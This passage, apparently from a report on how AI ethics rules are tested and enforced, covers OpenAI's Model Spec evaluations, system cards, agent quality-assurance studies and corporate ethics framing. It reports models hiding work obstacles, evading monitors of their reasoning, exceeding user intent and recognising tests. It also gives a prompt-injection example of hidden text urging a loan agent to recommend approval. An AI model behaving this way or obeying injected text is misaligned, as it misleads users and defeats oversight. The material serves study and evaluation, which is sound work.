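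Some clauses are much easier to test than others. Microsoft's draft requires a model to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. A tester can check this by giving the model a task it can finish only by breaking a rule. Anthropic's clause is harder to test because someone must decide what counts as drastic, much as the bank's engineer had to decide what counts as fair. Chan expects the hardest clauses to test will be those that require a model to balance two principles.

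### From a clause to a score

OpenAI has published the steps between its document and a test result in some detail. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe a procedure that runs roughly like this:

1. Researchers pick out 225 important clauses from the parts of the Model Spec that concern text.
2. With help from models such as GPT-5, they write 596 short conversations, each of which tests one clause. At least one researcher checks that each conversation is realistic and relevant.
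3. They give each conversation a rubric, a short note on what compliance means in that case. To check a rubric, they write sample answers, ask people to label each one as compliant or not, and see whether the rubric leads to the same verdict.
4. The model under test answers the conversation.
5. An automated grader, GPT-5 Thinking, reads the Model Spec, the conversation, the answer and the rubric, and gives a score from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and the median counts. A 6 or a 7 is a pass.
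6. The researchers compare the pass rates of different models and publish them.

Suppose a bank puts a chatbot based on one of these models on its website, and the bank's instructions to the chatbot don't mention a fee for early loan repayment. To test honesty, a researcher might write a conversation in which a customer asks whether a loan has such a fee. To pass under the rubric, the chatbot would have to admit that it doesn't know and tell the customer where to find out. Two people grading the answer would probably agree on whether it passed.

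Guo and Wolfe tested six models:

| Model | Conversations passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Newer models generally score higher, and Guo and Wolfe think part of the rise is real improvement. They expected some rise anyway, because OpenAI has changed the document since it trained the older models. The most recent scores are nearly flat. GPT-5.4 Thinking failed about 77 conversations and the older GPT-5 Thinking failed about 66, a difference that chance could easily explain.

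A score of 87% is hard to interpret. Guo and Wolfe warn readers not to take the absolute figures too seriously, because they did not weight the conversations by importance or by how often such situations arise. In one conversation, a developer has instructed a chatbot to reply only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three to choose from. A model that writes three haikus fails, which lowers its score as much as lying to a customer about a loan. The Model Spec also covers personality, style and quality of work, so a model could raise its score considerably without behaving any more ethically.

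Another weakness is that GPT-5 Thinking graded all the answers, including its own, and also got the highest score. This may be a coincidence, but a model that misreads a rule when it answers may well misread the same rule when it grades. The human checks on the rubrics reduce this risk but don't eliminate it.

The test also has fewer than three conversations for each clause, so it can't show much about any particular clause. The users in these conversations make simple, everyday requests and don't try to trick the model. The test leaves out images and agents (programs that let a model take actions such as running commands or sending email), which OpenAI tests internally by other means.

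Once a company has published its document, outsiders can run a similar test. *SpecEval* (2025) audits 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. One model writes prompts to test each statement in a company's document, another answers them, and a judge model assesses the answers. In the main analysis, the company's own model both answers and judges. This is a modest standard, but a failure is informative because the company can hardly object that its own model misunderstood its values. A pass is less informative, for the same reason as GPT-5 Thinking's high score.

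Chan complains that outsiders often can't tell which rules a company has tested. Much of the public evidence is in system cards, the reports on tests and safeguards that developers publish with new models. Under the Model Spec, a model should stay within the scope it has agreed with the user and pause for approval when appropriate. According to Chan, the system card for GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model, discussed whether the model avoids destroying data but did not clearly evaluate whether it pauses when it should.

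Chan proposes that each system card report a test for every behaviour in the document, or explain why there isn't one. An auditor could then trace each rule to its evidence, as Zhou and Chen's method allows for ethical requirements. This seems reasonable, although Chan recognises that a company under pressure to show high compliance might make its rules vaguer, or drop the ones it expects its models to break.

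### Can a bad result stop a release?

At the bank, a model that fails its fairness test does not advance unless the head of lending gives written reasons. OpenAI has a comparable rule for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

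The rules about ordinary conduct, such as honesty with users, are less definite. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI writes that its evaluations "inform" its training, launch and mitigation plans, but a result can inform a launch without delaying it. Guo and Wolfe also use "inform" for OpenAI's more detailed safety and capability tests, and present their own suite as a complement to those tests. The scores in their table are for models that OpenAI had already released.

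OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra mentions a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". Alignment means, roughly, that a model does what its developers and users intend. If the process works as its name suggests, even OpenAI's staff can't use a model that fails. But the overview gives no pass mark, so nobody outside the company can tell how badly a model would have to behave to fail. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, also places alignment tests at the stage of internal deployment.

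OpenAI mostly reports its results as comparisons with the previous model. For example, it simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its internal use of Codex, its coding agent, and GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Tasks from real work are probably a better guide to everyday conduct than invented conversations, and a comparison is easier to interpret than a standalone score such as 87%.

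But comparing a new model with an earlier one is a weak test if the earlier one behaved badly. OpenAI reported in the system card for GPT-5.6 that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended in coding tasks, including by doing things they had not asked for. OpenAI said this was still rare, and released the model. Part of Astra's improvement may therefore be a recovery from an earlier decline. The bank would have a similar problem if it replaced its three-point limit with a rule that each new model must be no less fair than the last, and then made exceptions.

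Some evidence suggests that bad conduct by its models changes OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that the company put its largest planned run of one kind of training on hold while it checked its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment.

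Delays like these are expensive, so they are better evidence of uptake than a policy document would be. However, the company itself reported them, and the long-running model's problem was discovered through use rather than testing. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model might do.

Anthropic also publishes system cards and has a safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Chan observes that companies' safety frameworks tend to focus on catastrophic risks, whereas behaviour documents cover a much wider range of conduct. A company might, for example, have a rule against flattering users and even test for it, but set no score that would stop a release. Microsoft's code is still a draft, so the company has not yet trained a model to follow it.

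### GPT-6.2, a release with mixed results

OpenAI released the models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, they scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

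This kind of omission can do damage. Suppose the bank asks an agent to summarise 200 loan applications, and the file with one woman's payslips won't open. If the agent reports that it has finished and doesn't mention the file, the bank's staff may conclude that she has no income and refuse her the loan, without anyone knowing that something went wrong.

OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions. That helps Codex users, but a bank that builds its own agent on the same model may have to discover the problem and write the instructions itself.

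*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card's other findings. The new models were worse at resisting jailbreaks (prompts meant to get a model to break its rules), and OpenAI responded by changing which high-risk requests the models refuse. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for reporting the jailbreak problem plainly, but the similar alignment scores do not reassure him. He expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow as models improve, so he thinks a company whose scores stay level is falling behind. Models increasingly notice when they are being tested, which makes good conduct in a test weaker evidence of good conduct in use.

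OpenAI runs many of the same tests on each release, so readers can see that GPT-6.2 got worse in some respects. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, has sections on whether the model respects warnings and whether it deceives users when a search tool is broken. It also covers outside evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. OpenAI's October system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), includes both tests and adds one called Blocker Deception, which is also in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

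But repeated tests can't determine whether taking fewer improper actions makes up for concealing more obstacles. OpenAI evidently thought the overall result was acceptable, since it released both models, but it is less clear who made that judgement or how. The procedure in the *Preparedness Framework* covers dangerous capabilities, which don't include failing to mention a missing file. The company's leaders or product teams probably made the decision, and the woman whose payslips wouldn't open had no say in it.

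As with test-driven ethics, setting the limits in advance would help. If OpenAI had set a limit for concealed obstacles before testing GPT-6.2, the system card could have shown whether the models met it and, if not, who approved the exception and why.

### What developers of agents test

OpenAI can test its own model, but developers who build an agent around it have to test the rest of the agent. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects that each had at least 100 stars (user endorsements) on the code-sharing site GitHub in May 2026. The agents wrote software, controlled web browsers, did research or worked as personal assistants. Reviewers looked through each project's code, settings, documents and tests, and recorded how the agent could act, what controls limited it, what its developers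 tested, and which sequences of actions might lead to harm.

| Kind of test | Projects that had it |
|---|---|
| Conventional software tests | 137 (87%) |
| Tests of safety or security limits | 95 (61%) |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or simulated attacks | 78 (50%) |
| Tests with manipulative or hostile instructions | 8 (5%) |

Conventional tests check, for example, whether the program saves its settings correctly. They are useful because many agent failures begin as ordinary bugs. Tests of safety and security limits come closer to testing conduct. One project, for example, checks that its agent can't visit websites the user has prohibited and that passwords don't end up in its copy of a web page.

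The rarest tests include those for prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material the agent will read. A loan applicant could upload a payslip with white text on a white background telling the agent to recommend approval. A person would never see the text, but the agent might obey it. Among the projects where outside material could influence the agent this way, 98% had no test for it.

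Controls were much more common than tests of them. Of the 152 projects whose agents could take similar actions by several routes, 142 had some form of approval or authorisation. But a control on one route may not cover the others. The bank might require an employee to approve every email its agent drafts during the day, and overlook an overnight program that lets the same agent send reminders to a thousand customers without approval. A test of the daytime approval button would pass without detecting this gap.

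Dai and colleagues recommend attaching controls to whatever needs protection, such as customers' data, so that the same limit applies to every route to it. They also recommend that each powerful route have a test that fails if somebody removes the control. This is good advice and fairly easy to follow, because an engineer can switch off a control, such as an approval step, then run the tests and see whether any fail.

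The study counts what is visible in the projects' files, so it doesn't show whether a control works or whether a risky sequence of actions has ever caused harm. Commercial companies may test their agents more thoroughly, or less. The reviewers settled disagreements by discussion and did not measure how often they disagreed. This matters because the two analysts who looked for hazards in hiring often marked different ones.

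The study is also limited as evidence about ethics because its categories cover files, passwords, commands and permissions, but not whether an agent treats people fairly or tells them the truth. A project could follow every recommendation and still produce an agent that gives worse advice to women than to men.

### Has "safety" replaced "ethics"?

Some researchers think this narrowing is visible in how companies talk. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* analyses 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 used the word "ethics" or a closely related word, and 11 of those used it once. In 2024, "safe" and its variants appeared 687 times, "risk" 386 times and "ethics" seven times. The article with the most mentions announced a new chief compliance officer, and the word appeared only in the title of the officer's previous job at Uber. OpenAI had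 labelled 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven mentioned ethics in the text.

The study concludes that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety and alignment, and treats this as ethics washing. The figures support a slightly different interpretation, that OpenAI talks about safety far more than it used to but never talked much about ethics on its website. The word "ethics" did not appear in the articles from 2015 to 2018, so there was very little for "safety" to replace. Safety words outnumbered it by about 60 to 1 in 2019 and about 98 to 1 in 2024.

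Word counts can also mislead. "Policy" was very common in 2017 and 2018, mainly because it is a technical term in reinforcement learning, a way of training models by reward. Some 2019 mentions of "safety" refer to Safety Gym, a piece of software. And a company can do ethical work without calling it ethics. The Model Spec has rules about honesty and privacy, and the system card for GPT-6 Astra includes tests of how the model treats users under 18 and people with mental health problems. Most ethicists would count these as ethical questions, and an engineer may find them easier to act on when they are called safety questions.

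OpenAI's research papers are a little more evidence that word choice depends on the audience. Of 180 publications, 31 mentioned ethics, more than four times the website's rate. Two of the three papers with the most mentions had co-authors from outside the company.

The study's concern about what gets left out is more persuasive than its counts. It argues that talk of safety favours staff who work on technical problems and compliance, and that talk of alignment favours machine-learning researchers over social scientists and the communities AI affects. It infers this from language and does not examine whom OpenAI hired or consulted. But the tests have a similar bias. They examine what a model does in one conversation or task, because a grader can score that. Nobody can write a rubric for whether a company should build a product, or who will lose their job because of it. Chan makes the related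 point that behaviour documents do not cover how developers plan to respond to economic disruption.

Fairness between groups is easier to test than either of these, but it is not prominent in the recent results. No heading in the first nine chapters of OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra mentions fairness or bias. The card covers jailbreaks, broken search tools and obedience to warnings, but a bank that wanted to use the model to answer questions about loans would probably have to write its own test of whether the model gives women and men equally good advice.

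## Does presenting ethics as quality or safety change what product teams do?

A test result changes a product only if somebody with authority over the product acts on it. In many technology companies, a responsible AI team runs the fairness tests, while a separate product team decides what to build and when to release it. If the bank worked this way, its responsible AI team could report the five-point gap in the loan model but would have to persuade the lending product's manager to fix it.

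Following Winfield's slogan that ethics is the new quality, the responsible AI team could leave out justice and describe the gap as a defect, since the model is turning away women who would repay. In interviews, most people who make such arguments for a living thought it helps when the fix is also good for business, but the threat of legal trouble seems to work better. It is much harder to establish whether the wording itself makes any difference.

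### Ethics teams that own no product

For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people in the United States between February and July 2023. The participants worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies, or had done so in the previous three years. Half worked for social media companies and half for companies that sell to other businesses, and 18 were at firms with at least 80,000 employees. They included engineers, product managers and researchers, but no lawyers or policy staff, because the study was about the people closest to the products.

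One participant's team had its own engineers, designers and product managers but no product, so its members had to look around the company for products to work on. Sixteen of the 26 participants said they spent time building friendly relations with product teams, often outside their official duties, because otherwise they might not hear about a new product until it was too late to change it. The people who let them get involved tended to already have a personal interest in fairness.

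The study's best evidence that quality assurance changes products comes from companies that had since replaced these favours with a formal review before release. One participant remembered "banging on virtual doors" to get teams to take part while the review was still optional. Once leaders made it compulsory, teams had to submit risk assessments and test results, much as they did for privacy, accessibility and security. Senior managers read these documents closely enough to ask about cherry-picked data, and reviewers could demand essential changes before launch.

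But a formal review doesn't guarantee any power over the decision. An applied scientist at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures recalled that, for one high-priority launch, the ethics team had three months and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

### Law, quality and crisis

Product teams plan in periods of two weeks to three months and want to know how a piece of work will help them meet their targets. An ethics team can rarely tell them. It may be warning about a harm that hasn't happened, and if the product team prevents that harm, nobody can point to it afterwards. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff dealt with this by presenting their concerns as one of three things companies already worry about: regulation, product quality or a public crisis.

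Ahlawat and colleagues conclude that preparing for regulation was the most effective way to change what product teams did. Thirteen of their participants described taking guidance from legal and policy staff or choosing their work according to legal risk. Some companies set up whole teams to document models for legislation or to make the delivery of advertisements fairer. One participant said that if a single lawyer calls something a legal requirement, "this will override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement".

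The manager of the bank's lending product can argue about whether a five-point gap is unfair, but can't easily overrule the bank's lawyers on discrimination law.

Other evidence partly supports this conclusion. In their review of 161 studies, Deng and colleagues found four surveys that compared how practitioners rank values, and privacy ranked first in all four. Privacy is also the area where technology companies have had the most laws to follow. Practitioners in Europe were more aware of responsible AI than those elsewhere, and often attributed this to European regulation.

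However, the review also covers early studies of finance, healthcare and human resources, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied. Under legal pressure, organisations in these fields often made fairness testing a formal requirement, but they rarely gave anyone the support or expertise to do it properly, and the testing remained improvised.

Participants who presented ethics as a matter of quality looked for changes that would make a product both fairer and more successful. One product manager at a social media company imagined a platform on which racial bias affected how much creators could earn, and called this a "big trustbuster for the customer experience". People who worked on language models could argue that businesses won't buy a chatbot that invents facts or abuses customers.

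Some participants used the language of product teams as a tactic to avoid an argument about values. Others sincerely thought that an ethical product is one that works well for every user, which is close to Winfield's view.

The bank's fairness gap suits the quality argument well. Raising the approval rate for the 4,000 women in the test to the men's rate would add 200 customers, all of whom repay, so the manager could agree to it without having any view about justice.

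Ethics staff had the most control in a crisis, when something had gone wrong in public or a company feared it would, such as before an election. One participant said they could then be "more heavy-handed in how we fix the model". Some of these changes lasted. One engineer's method for distinguishing between types of sensitive content during high-risk periods grew into a broader project on sensitive content.

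Emergencies also produce bad fixes. Before public demonstrations of its new products, one company introduced a list of blocked words that broke other systems in the company. A crisis also usually comes too late to help the people whose treatment caused it. Participants who worked on generative AI at different companies said their colleagues had known before release about some of the problems that later made the news, but had not prioritized them.

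These findings rest on what participants thought had worked. Ahlawat and colleagues did not count how many requests of each kind succeeded, so the ranking of regulation above quality is the participants' judgement. It is plausible, since they had tried both.

### A fairness score beside the sales figures

Technology companies often test a change by giving it to a random group of users and comparing them with users who still have the old version, which is called an A/B test. Some ethics teams had built measures of fairness or toxicity into the software that runs these tests, so engineers saw them automatically next to the business results. This spreads a measure efficiently, because the ethics team doesn't have to visit every product team and engineers don't have to remember to look for it.

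Teams also designed the measures for busy people. A global company may have hundreds of groups of users to compare, and no engineer can quickly judge a model from hundreds of numbers. One team therefore considered summaries, such as how widely performance varies across groups. Another changed the charts in its tool after reading research on how people use fairness software. These changes make the measures easier to act on, although a summary can hide the model's poor performance for a small group.

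A participant whose team had added a fairness measure to its company's testing software said that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another". A product team could see a bad score and still release the change.

Ahlawat and colleagues suggest measuring how often this happens by recording each time a change exceeds the limit on a bias measure and somebody approves it anyway. Suppose the bank tests 200 changes to its lending product in a year, 30 exceed the fairness limit, and the bank releases 24 of those, or 80%. That figure should be compared with the release rate for the 170 changes that stayed within the limit. If the bank released 145 of them, or 85%, then failing the fairness test made almost no difference to whether a change was released. If it had released only six of the 30 that failed, the test would probably be influencing decisions.

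The bank would also have to look at results from before the final test. If a team sees a bad score in March and repairs the model by April, the records will show a pass, which hides the fact that the measure worked as intended. None of this would be expensive, since the software already stores the results.

Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. Measuring a problem requires almost nothing from a product team, but fixing it may mean collecting new data, delaying a launch or removing a feature that customers like. In one case, an ethics team wanted a generative AI product to refuse certain sensitive requests, but the product team considered the ability to answer them a selling point. As a compromise, the product team kept the feature and accepted stricter limits elsewhere.

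About a dozen participants said that they had limited insight into how product teams made such decisions, or that ethics was only one of the things the teams weighed. Several didn't think they should make the decision themselves. One was frustrated when product teams cut corners to go faster, but still thought product managers should have the final say, since a model also has to be useful and affordable. This position is reasonable if the product manager is accountable for harm as well as for the launch. At most of these companies, product teams had no clear incentive to take ethics into account.

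### Problems that are not defects

The quality argument works by showing a product team that its goals match the ethics team's, so the argument is of little use when they don't. One product manager who worked mainly on fairness told Ahlawat and colleagues that there was "virtually no way" to get a problem fixed if it carried no near-term legal risk and fixing it would seriously hurt the product.

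This argument does little to help small groups, because companies measure quality by the number of users affected. An engineer at a social media company wanted to promote better local content to help people take part in their communities' civic life. The team that owned the product resisted because this "little sliver of content" wouldn't affect its main targets. The bank might respond the same way to a problem that affects only the 50 applicants a year who have recently left prison.

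Some participants also complained that their teams had shifted to legal compliance, which left little time for explaining decisions or giving users more control. One said the work now served the company and not "the people who are actually going to be using these products". So the regulatory argument, which influences product teams most, can also narrow what an ethics team does.

Sometimes the easiest way to protect a product makes its social effects worse. A company can avoid embarrassing answers about a minority by blocking any output that mentions it, but the product then behaves as though those people don't exist. Executives at one platform wanted to make it more entertaining by reducing all civic and political content. Employees working on information integrity had to point out that some of this content, including news, was valuable to society.

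Suppose the bank's responsible AI team also raises the case of the man who repaid his loan but lost his flat. The team can't honestly tell the product manager that his case is a defect, because he was an excellent customer by the bank's usual measures. An affordability check would also cost the bank some profitable loans. The team could still cite regulation, if the law requires lenders to check affordability, or wait for a newspaper to report the case.

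Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, a first version with just enough features to release. The name is a little harsh, because making a product work equally well for everyone is worth doing even if it also makes money. The 200 women who get loans benefit whatever the bank's reason for changing its model. But a company that hears about ethics only as quality could come to believe that it has no ethical problems beyond the ones it has fixed.

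Deng and colleagues report similar worries in other research. Many practitioners had persuaded leaders to invest in responsible AI by citing reputation, customers' trust and lower legal costs, but practitioners in many studies also thought that arguments from profit tended to produce superficial compliance. In a 2024 study of boards that review algorithms, Hadley and colleagues described companies that adopted ethical practices only when those practices suited their business.

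### How advocates choose their words

Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2025), in *RAI Advocacy*, looked more closely at the conversations. They interviewed 22 people who considered themselves advocates for responsible AI, 16 of them at a single large technology company where two of the researchers also worked. Only eight of the 22 had responsible AI as part of their official job. Six trained or advised product teams as volunteers, and the remaining eight spoke up when a problem arose in their ordinary work.

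The researchers collected 184 passages in which participants described their advocacy, sorted them into 21 strategies, and merged overlapping ones to get 14. One strategy is to tie responsible AI to business goals and product needs. Another is to build on what colleagues already believe and value, for example by appealing to their concern for safety.

Several of these techniques avoid the vocabulary of ethics. Advocates may drop the term "responsible AI" and talk about good user experience instead. Or they may show a team that it has been doing responsible AI all along by pointing to a decision it made about privacy. An engineer who hears this has less reason to see ethics as unfamiliar extra work.

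Duran and colleagues draw on earlier research that helps explain why this might work. Employees are often reluctant to raise moral objections at work, which organisational researchers call the "moral mum effect". Telling a colleague that a product is unethical can sound like an accusation, and it is especially risky for someone junior. People don't take offence in the same way at a report of a poor user experience. If the bank's analyst says that the loan model wrongs women, the engineer who built it may defend herself, but she may simply look into the problem if told that the model is missing good customers.

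But the same research suggests that people who regularly raise ethical issues make it easier for others to do so, particularly when leaders join in. If a company's advocates always describe ethical problems in other terms, such as quality or safety, it may fix more of them in the short term but still have nobody who feels able to object to a problem that doesn't fit those terms.

The study is limited as evidence of what works. The researchers asked advocates for examples of their work and advice to others, but did not check whether products changed. Advocates may well remember the conversations that went well. Only three of the 22 worked in engineering or data science, while ten worked in product management. Duran and colleagues say they are sharing lessons, not describing the whole industry. But the six participants from other organisations reported very similar experiences, which makes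 it less likely that the findings reflect the habits of one company.

This study and the one by Ahlawat and colleagues contain little about safety as opposed to quality. Appealing to safety is one of many techniques on the advocates' list. The practitioners who heard about FMEA and STPA doubted that either method would change product teams' incentives. Safety language might be more persuasive at companies that build advanced AI models, where staff already talk about safety constantly, but Deng and colleagues list such companies among the places researchers still need to study.

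### More testing, same priorities

The studies Deng and colleagues reviewed show that fairness testing became more routine after 2023. Attitudes may have changed too. Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought people in their field had begun to take AI ethics more seriously. Because the interviewees were the same, a change of sample can't explain the difference.

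Checklists followed a similar course. Madaio and colleagues designed fairness checklists with practitioners in 2020, when few people used such lists in their daily work. In a 2024 study, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio and other colleagues observed data scientists and product managers rewriting the items on a fairness checklist and fitting them into the tools they already used. For example, the bank's team might replace "consider who could be harmed" with an instruction to compare refusals for part-time and full-time workers before each release. The study suggests that a checklist becomes useful only after somebody has adapted it in this way, so a firm can't just download one and expect its engineers to follow it.

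Deng and colleagues contrast the two checklist studies to show progress. But the studies were conducted separately, so some of the difference may be due to who took part.

Companies have been much slower to change their priorities. More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that firms often treat responsible AI as less important than other AI development. Practitioners in two of the studies, from 2024 and 2025, said unreasonable deadlines had limited them to superficial checks for bias. Startups seem to find it even harder to prioritize responsible AI, because they are trying to survive and have no staff dedicated to it.

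More than 100 papers also criticize tools and processes for being too abstract. In a 2024 survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, Bughin found that companies struggled to apply guidelines published by large technology firms, largely because the guidelines didn't correspond to particular stages of building a model.

These totals count the papers that report a complaint, so they don't measure how many companies it applies to. A paper counts the same whether one participant raised the problem or all of them did, and some of the papers are from 2019. Still, so many researchers probably wouldn't keep hearing that ethics has low priority if better presentation had solved the problem.

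Some changes that seem to help have nothing to do with presentation. A few companies now include the quality of documentation in employees' performance targets, which gives engineers a reason to write good records whether their managers call it ethics or quality. Ahlawat and colleagues similarly recommend adding shared ethics goals to product teams' official targets.

Angelina Wang, Datta and Dickerson addressed how to win corporate support in *Strategies for increasing corporate responsible AI prioritization* (2024). According to Deng and colleagues, one of the paper's suggestions was a whistleblower programme that would let employees raise concerns outside the company when internal channels fail. This assumes that persuasion will sometimes fail, however well advocates choose their words. The programme would also give employees more influence inside the company, since a product manager may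 listen more carefully to a complaint that could reach a journalist. But employees who use such a programme take a serious personal risk, and researchers have yet to work out how outside organisations could protect them.

### Two controlled experiments

A controlled experiment could separate the effect of wording from other influences, but only two of the 161 papers reported one, and Deng and colleagues don't name them. The most likely candidates are among the studies they cite, and none of those candidates compared a quality argument with an ethical one.

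The clearest match to this question is *‘It wasn’t me’* (Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons, 2024), an online experiment that randomly assigned 263 programmers in the United States to one of two messages. One message gave programmers a high degree of responsibility, in line with the view that people decide what technology does. The other gave them little, in line with the view that technology develops by itself and people can't do much about it. The researchers then measured how strongly the programmers intended to correct bias in AI systems, especially bias against marginalised groups.

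Programmers who read the high-responsibility message expressed stronger intentions to correct bias. The difference came from people who were comfortable with inequality between social groups, as measured by a personality scale. Those who preferred equality had strong intentions whichever message they read.

This is encouraging for those who hope to influence engineers with a message, particularly after the ACM code experiment found no effect. It also suggests that the message matters most for people who don't already agree with it, and they are presumably the people advocates most want to reach. But the experiment compared two opposite messages, so it can't show whether one made programmers more responsible or the other gave them an excuse. Engineers also rarely hear the second message at work, since few managers tell them that technology is beyond human control. Finally, the experiment measured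 intentions, and a programmer who intends to correct bias may still drop the idea when her manager asks about the deadline.

The other experiment may be Boyd's (2020) study of the datasheets that accompany training data, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*. Boyd gave engineers a problem involving unfamiliar facial recognition data and asked them to think aloud while they worked. Only some had a datasheet. Those engineers noticed ethical issues earlier and more often, and they relied heavily on the datasheets to understand the issues.

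This result better supports the case for quality assurance, because a datasheet is an ordinary quality document. It gave the engineers relevant facts while they were deciding what to do with the data, and nobody had to use a new vocabulary to persuade them to care about ethics. At the bank, a datasheet might record that the past loans came mostly from customers in permanent jobs, and an engineer who read that might wonder how the model would treat agency nurses. But noticing an issue is only the first step towards acting on it, and engineers in a think-aloud session don't have a launch deadline to meet.

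Another candidate is the evaluation of Farsight, a tool that alerts people to possible harms while they are writing instructions for a language model. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) recruited 42 people who built AI prototypes at a large American technology company. They compared the full tool, and a simpler version with only the alerts and a sidebar, with commonly used resources. They assessed how well the tools helped people anticipate harms, which again comes well before a decision about a product.

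A company could test the effect of the wording with little extra work. Whenever its responsible AI team found a problem, it would write two versions of the same report, describing the problem as unfair in one and as a defect in the other. It would send the product team one version, chosen at random, and check six months later whether the team had fixed the problem. Suppose teams normally fix 40% of the problems they hear about, and calling them defects would raise that to 55%. By a standard calculation, the company would need about 170 reports of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large technology company might collect that many in a year, though a small bank would take years.

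### Other explanations

Without such an experiment, it is hard to tell how much difference the quality argument made, because advocates don't choose their arguments at random. They call a problem a defect when fixing it would help the product, and product teams are most willing to fix those problems anyway. If the bank's responsible AI team describes ten cheap repairs as quality and ten expensive ones as justice, quality will look like the better argument even if the product manager decides on cost alone.

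During the same years, governments also proposed laws on AI, and Deng and colleagues report that companies wrote policies and created specialist jobs before the laws took effect. A product team that began to fix more problems in 2023 may have been responding to a new argument, a new colleague whose job was to help, or a lawyer who had read the draft legislation. Often all three probably contributed, and interviews can't show how much each one mattered.

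Management backing may be the most important of these influences. Many of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed said that support from particular executives had given their teams money, staff and help in disputes over what to fix before a release. They also described what happened when that support weakened. Several participants lost their jobs before the study or soon after their interviews. Product teams that had once cooperated might stop when under pressure to deliver products. The advocates could presumably make the same arguments before and after, so the wording can't explain why people stopped listening.

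The weakness of ethics teams is also an old problem. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 practitioners about what helps and hinders responsible AI inside organisations. According to Ahlawat and colleagues' summary, major obstacles included decisions nobody was accountable for and projects chosen haphazardly in response to events. Three years later, Ahlawat and colleagues found more reviews and documents and better tools, but ethics teams still had little authority over products.

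Some evidence points the other way. Compulsory release reviews gave ethics staff more power in negotiations, and companies introduced these reviews by treating ethics like privacy and security, which is effectively a quality approach. The language of quality probably helped some executives accept the reviews. If so, it may have mainly influenced the people who design a company's procedures, and only indirectly the engineers who follow them.

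The two interview studies of framing largely leave out the engineers themselves. Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed nine engineers, but all of them worked on AI ethics, and Duran and colleagues interviewed only advocates. The interviewees can describe how they made their case and whether the product changed, but they are less reliable on why it changed, because the product team made the decision, often in a meeting the interviewees didn't attend. A manager who released a model despite a bad fairness score could say whether the word "defect" would have made a difference, or whether the launch date had already determined the decision.

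## Do required audits, checklists and quality systems improve outcomes?

Nobody has to persuade a product manager to adopt a compulsory procedure. A law can require a bank to audit its lending software every year and fine it for refusing. But the bank could comply fully and still reject as many creditworthy applicants as before.

Surgeons and manufacturers have used audits, checklists and quality systems for decades. Researchers have counted deaths and injuries under these procedures, with mixed results, but almost nobody has done this for AI. The procedures seem to prevent harm when staff get the training and support to follow them, or when inspectors look for the harm itself. A requirement alone can produce little more than reports that everyone is following it.

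### One checklist, two results

The World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team confirms aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. The team checks who the patient is and what operation they need, confirms that they have had antibiotics, and counts the sponges. Everyone also introduces themselves by name.

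Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle and London to Manila and Ifakara, Tanzania. They compared patients before and after each hospital introduced it and found that the death rate fell by almost half. Hospitals around the world soon adopted the checklist. Starting in July 2010, the Canadian province of Ontario required its hospitals to publish how often they used one.

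*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) used health records to compare three months of surgery before 101 hospitals introduced checklists with three months after. It adjusted for differences in patients' age, health and type of operation.

| | Eight hospitals (2009) | Ontario (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Size, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 109,341 and 106,370 operations |
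| How the checklist arrived | Local project leaders, training, visits | Compulsory public reporting |
| Deaths | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |

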